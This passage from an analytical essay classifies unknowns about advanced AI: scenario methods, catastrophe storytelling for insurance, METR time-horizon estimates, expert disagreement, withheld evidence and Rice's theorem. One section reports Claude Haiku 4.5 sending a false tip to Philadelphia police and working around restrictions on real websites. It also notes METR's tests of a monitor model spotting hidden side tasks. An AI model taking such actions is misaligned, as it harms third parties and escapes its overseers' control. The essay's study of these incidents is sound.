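1. They split the future of AI into 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions, for a stated total of 47. The dimension for timing, for example, has advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or in more than 40.
2. They asked experts to rate how likely each condition was and how much impact it would have. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge.
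3. They paired the conditions and averaged the scores. An AI with general abilities scored 0.51 for likelihood, and a competitive race to develop it scored 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53.
4. They removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120.
5. They used an algorithm to sort these pairs into four groups with similar scores, and then wrote a scenario for each group.

In the mildest scenario, countries turn inward and advanced AI arrives after about 2062. In another, companies grow more powerful than states while technology changes too fast for institutions to manage. In a third, many limited systems become capable together by communicating over networks. In the most dangerous, AI's abilities jump suddenly before 2042, during an arms race. This scenario ranked as the least likely of the four in the experts' ratings. The dates are now useful mainly as a record of what experts thought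 in 2022.

The scores are not probabilities, although they look like them. A pair of conditions cannot be more likely than either condition in it, so a pair that includes a condition at 0.51 cannot have a probability of 0.53. The experts also gave the three periods for the arrival of advanced AI likelihoods of 42%, 66% and 43%, which add up to 151%. The numbers may still show which conditions the experts took more seriously, but they support Bareis and colleagues' complaint that figures can make a judgement look more exact than it is.

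Zwicky's method combines one condition from each dimension, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 possible futures. (The multiplication covers 46 conditions, one fewer than the stated total.) Kilian and colleagues call this number of futures "quite comprehensive and exhaustive" and write that their four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures".

That claim is mistaken, because the number of combinations doesn't show that the lists are complete. Every future in the model combines one condition from each of the 14 lists, so a condition that is on none of the lists is in none of the futures, whether there are 16 of them or 15 million. In the same way, a racegoer's list of every combination of horse and weather would not include a shopping mall. Adding a fourth condition to one of the three-condition dimensions would create 5,038,848 futures that the original model doesn't contain.

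One of the model's conditions is "other". This makes the list complete in name, but an expert has little basis for rating the impact of a condition that isn't described.

The method is better at finding unnoticed links between familiar things, such as the drug interactions in Smithson's example, because a table of every pair prompts people to ask about each one. Kilian and colleagues got some results of this sort, including a scenario in which safety standards hold up despite a hostile international climate, a combination they say is rare in similar scenarios.

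### Making the list longer

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot estimate the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI because they do not know which catastrophes to assign probabilities to. The paper's terms come from economics and include "radical uncertainty", John Kay and Mervyn King's phrase for a situation in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. The phrase is close in meaning to what Faber and colleagues called ignorance.

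Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so the main question is how often the drug causes it. This was true even in the calcitonin case, since everyone involved knew what cancer was. They argue that with AI, people often cannot describe the harm itself. They point out that medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared definitions, tests and reporting systems that let researchers count harms from drugs.

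A standard insurance model shows why the description matters. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If an insurer expects one flood every ten years, with an average loss of $2 million, the expected loss over 20 years is $4 million. To use the model, the insurer has to know what sort of event it is counting and roughly what one costs. A catastrophe that nobody has imagined has no rate and no cost, so the insurer leaves it out of the sum. The estimate then comes out too low, and nothing in the figure reveals the gap.

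Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. They propose moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one before anybody calculates a risk. One team would write detailed stories of disasters, and insurance underwriters would then judge how likely each disaster was and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process regularly.

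There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance. For a 2024 exercise, the government told insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate property damage, losses from interrupted business and claims from injured workers. No such attack had taken place, but the description was detailed enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers were in the area.

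Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their mathematical model that this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone, given reasonable assumptions about its cost. They also find that the people who write the stories should work independently of those who put numbers on them, and that the stories should explain what causes a disaster and what might reduce the damage. They expect the process to also calm some fears, because an underwriter may give very little weight to a dramatic but implausible story.

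Bareis and colleagues would probably have doubts about this. They warn that dramatic stories draw attention away from other problems and that numbers make speculation seem authoritative, and dark speculation uses both. Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, even if it makes the story more convincing. Keeping the underwriters separate is a sensible precaution against authors who believe in their own stories. But the underwriters would still have no records of past losses to work from, so their figures for an unprecedented AI disaster would be guesses, though more disinterested ones.

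The choice of storytellers probably matters as much as the choice of underwriters. Smithson's preliminary experiments suggest that preconceptions spoil lists of this kind, and almost everyone who works on AI risk has preconceptions. A team drawn from one company or one school of thought could write hundreds of scenarios that all describe similar failures. Bareis and colleagues' complaint about missing disciplines applies here, because an expert on electricity grids or labour disputes might think of failures that would not occur to a computer scientist.

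Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove all of this ignorance. It is also not obvious when a team should stop. A team cannot count the disasters it has not imagined, and a month without new ideas may mean only that the team has run out of imagination.

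## Sorting current unknowns about advanced AI

This sorting is an illustration. Nobody appears to have applied Smithson's taxonomy to these unknowns before, and another reader could reasonably place some of them elsewhere.

### How long a task can AI complete?

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, largely in software. They had 13 models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

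p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which p = 1/2. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a ten-hour horizon would then complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

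In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Taking the 27 hours for the time an AI spends working is an example of what Smithson calls confusion, mistaking one thing for another.

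**Inaccuracy.** METR publishes an error range with each time horizon, and the range can be wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's March estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval itself is vagueness, because it is a visible range on a scale, while inaccuracy is any error the interval leaves out.

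In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) looked for errors of this sort. METR had treated the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although some times came from only a few attempts and others were guesses. If all the times were off by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 5 or about 28 hours.

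The doubling time is steadier because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth from one model to the next unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With growth this fast, even the error in the horizons matters less than it seems. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress.

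An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR adopted a larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (range 129 to 211) to 131 days, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

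Equal multiples of a time horizon may not mean equal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

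**Absence.** The main problem with very long tasks is that there are so few of them. The tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that models had nearly exhausted the expanded set by early 2026. Cotra counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures left, the data can show that a horizon is at least several hours but can hardly limit how high it goes, so the interval around 12 hours extends much further up than down.

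More money can fill some of this gap. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR added much longer tasks for its November report, but new tasks also make comparison harder. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's existing ones. The 27-hour figure cannot be used to tell which guess was closer, because it comes from different tasks.

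**Untopicality.** A computer scored every task in the original set, so the set excluded work whose quality a computer cannot check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics and cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models have improved at designing evaluations, though, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

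Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He used an estimate for September of 26.7 hours at 80% success, extrapolated from other benchmark scores to METR's measure. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 133-fold gap would amount to a delay of about two years. Naam argues that the internal horizon is growing more slowly, in which case the delay would keep getting longer.

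Some of the gap may come from which people were timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor a day may take an insider an hour, so a model's time horizon will look much shorter if it is based on the insider's time. The human time a task takes is therefore ambiguous unless we specify who is doing it.

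Work outside the original tasks is untopical for someone who quotes the 27-hour figure as a measure of what AI can do and sees no reason to ask about anything else. METR's researchers know about the gap and are trying to fill it, so for them this work is not untopical.

### Disagreement about the future

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and US adults whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected it would. The majorities of the two groups disagree, so someone who trusts both groups equally has conflictive uncertainty.

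The Korean forum post *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), which summarises the survey, describes its method. A polling company questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. The public could choose "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers counted only the predictions and left out these open admissions of ignorance, so the 39% is equivalent to between 31% and 34% of all members of the public asked. Employees did not have a "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. In a second poll of the public in September, the 39% rose to 44%.

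The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, and in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The conflict is mostly about how fast AI will improve. Staff see new models early and use them every day, which is a reason to give their answers more weight, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may profit from its success, which could bias them.

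A panel of experts and forecasters seems to contradict the staff even more sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

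But the 2030 and 2050 dates don't conflict, because they refer to different milestones. AI could make one great discovery in one field decades before it beats top professionals at everything from tax law to teaching. Calling both milestones "human-level AI" turns an ambiguity into a conflict. The figures also differ in type. The 91% is a share of people, not a probability, and 2050 is a group's median answer, with half of those experts giving that year or an earlier one.

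Some real disagreement probably remains. Sacher and colleagues also found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by 2030. That is closer to the panel's milestone, though it concerns only one company's jobs. Asking the staff the panel's question would show how much the two groups disagree.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, usually by working around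 a restriction instead of stopping.

Whether the tip was an unknown unknown depends on how one describes it. People had foreseen that an AI might misbehave on real systems. Months earlier, METR wrote in its *Progress Report* that it might study how companies could track and investigate such behaviour. But nobody may have thought of a false tip about a murder. Almost any event is unforeseen if described in enough detail, so "we could not have foreseen this" means little unless the speaker says how broad a type of event "this" is.

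Foreseeing a type of event is also different from knowing that one has happened. Anthropic's staff could have expected that a model would someday contact a stranger and still not have known, in August, that one had contacted the police in July. They would have known less than the contestant who knows that one of her answers is wrong but not which, because they could not be sure that there was anything to find. The makers of refrigerator chemicals, by contrast, knew that they were selling them but had not thought of the type of harm the chemicals would do.

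The police had the tip all along but did not know that an AI had written it. The two-month delay also combines two kinds of ignorance. At first, neither Anthropic nor the police knew where the tip had come from. After Anthropic detected it, only the police did not know.

These gaps have different remedies. Writing stories about possible disasters, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest, might have added false police reports to a list of things to watch for, but it would not have found this one. Finding it required a person or another AI to check what the model had done. METR has tested this kind of checking by giving agents a side task alongside their assigned one and having a second model look for signs of the side task. A deadline for telling the people affected would shorten the last part of the delay but not the first. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations,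 which prevents many incidents of this kind, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

### Withheld evidence

Some unknowns about AI exist because someone has decided that other people should not know. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to break into a hospital's network. Publishing the prompt would help other testers, but it would also help attackers. The tester might send it only to the developer and publish just the fact that a weakness exists, which would make the prompt taboo, in Smithson's sense, for everyone else.

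AI developers and evaluators also withhold information for reasons other than stopping attackers. METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bostrom has a separate category for this risk, in which a firm loses its intellectual property to rivals. METR keeps most of its own time-horizon tasks secret to stop AI models from training on them.

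METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. The redacted evidence is therefore a known unknown for readers, who cannot check it but can lower their confidence accordingly. Naam called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would often have replaced what Smithson calls a taboo with an ambiguity that METR and Anthropic already face.

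### What Rice's theorem rules out

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof can use the police tip as its example:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program, it correctly answers whether that program would ever send a false tip.
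2. Take any program P. Write a new program Q that runs P in isolation, where P cannot send anything, and sends a false tip if P finishes.
3. Q sends a false tip exactly when P finishes. By checking Q, the checker would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but that program may differ from one checker to the next, so the theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular AI system. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never write to the police, and engineers have proved much harder things about an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. Some programs have properties that can't be proved from a given set of axioms, such as a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms,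 but this gives no reason to think that a particular AI model is among them.

Melo and colleagues make a similar argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Scientific Reports, 2025). They accept that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI meets a non-trivial standard of alignment (behaving as people intend). They propose building systems from parts already proved to be aligned and requiring every system to halt after a finite number of steps.

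Halting alone does not make the question decidable, because a program that always halts can still accept infinitely many inputs. If the length of the input is also limited, the question is decidable, since a checker could in principle try every input. But a model that reads up to 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far more than anyone could ever test. In Smithson's terms this is closer to absence than to undecidability, and a cleverer proof might fill the gap. Rice's theorem is not a reason to stop looking for one, because the difficulty here is practical.

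A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "never sends a message to this address." The phrase "behaves as people intend" is not exact enough, and until someone defines it, the difficulty is ambiguity and vagueness.

### Overlap and guidance

One could object that these categories overlap. Work outside METR's tasks was an absence for METR, which had no data on it, but untopical for a careless reader, who didn't consider it relevant. Smithson's definition handles this fairly well because the labels apply to different parties and point to different remedies. METR has to build new tasks, while somebody has to tell the reader that the question matters.

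The taxonomy deals less well with a guessed human time for a 30-hour task. The measurement is absent and the guess may be inaccurate, so "absence" and "inaccuracy" both apply to the same person at once. This overlap need not discredit the taxonomy, but choosing between the labels makes no practical difference here, because the remedy for both is to pay someone to do the task.

The other objection is that naming a kind of ignorance does not tell anyone what to do about it. The usual reply is that different kinds call for different remedies, and several of the cases support this. One shared question might remove the ambiguity between the two milestones, but a larger sample of Anthropic's staff would not. The false tip was in a log that nobody had read, so more imagination would not have found it. Rice's theorem is a good reason to abandon the search for a universal checker and design systems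 that people can verify one at a time.

The reply fails where a remedy depends on a value judgement. Classifying Anthropic's redactions as a taboo does not settle whether the company should have made them. That depends on how much harm rivals could do with the evidence and how much the public loses without it, and outsiders cannot weigh either properly without seeing it. Bostrom's categories help a little, since reasons that concern attackers deserve different scrutiny from reasons that concern competitors. Similarly, knowing that Anthropic's staff and the public are in conflict does not show which group is right.

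The kinds of ignorance also don't each have their own remedy. The lack of long tasks with human baselines and the unknown origin of the police tip were both absences, but the first needed a million dollars to fix and the second needed a phone call. What would help in each case depended on costs, deadlines and the people involved, which Smithson's taxonomy doesn't include.
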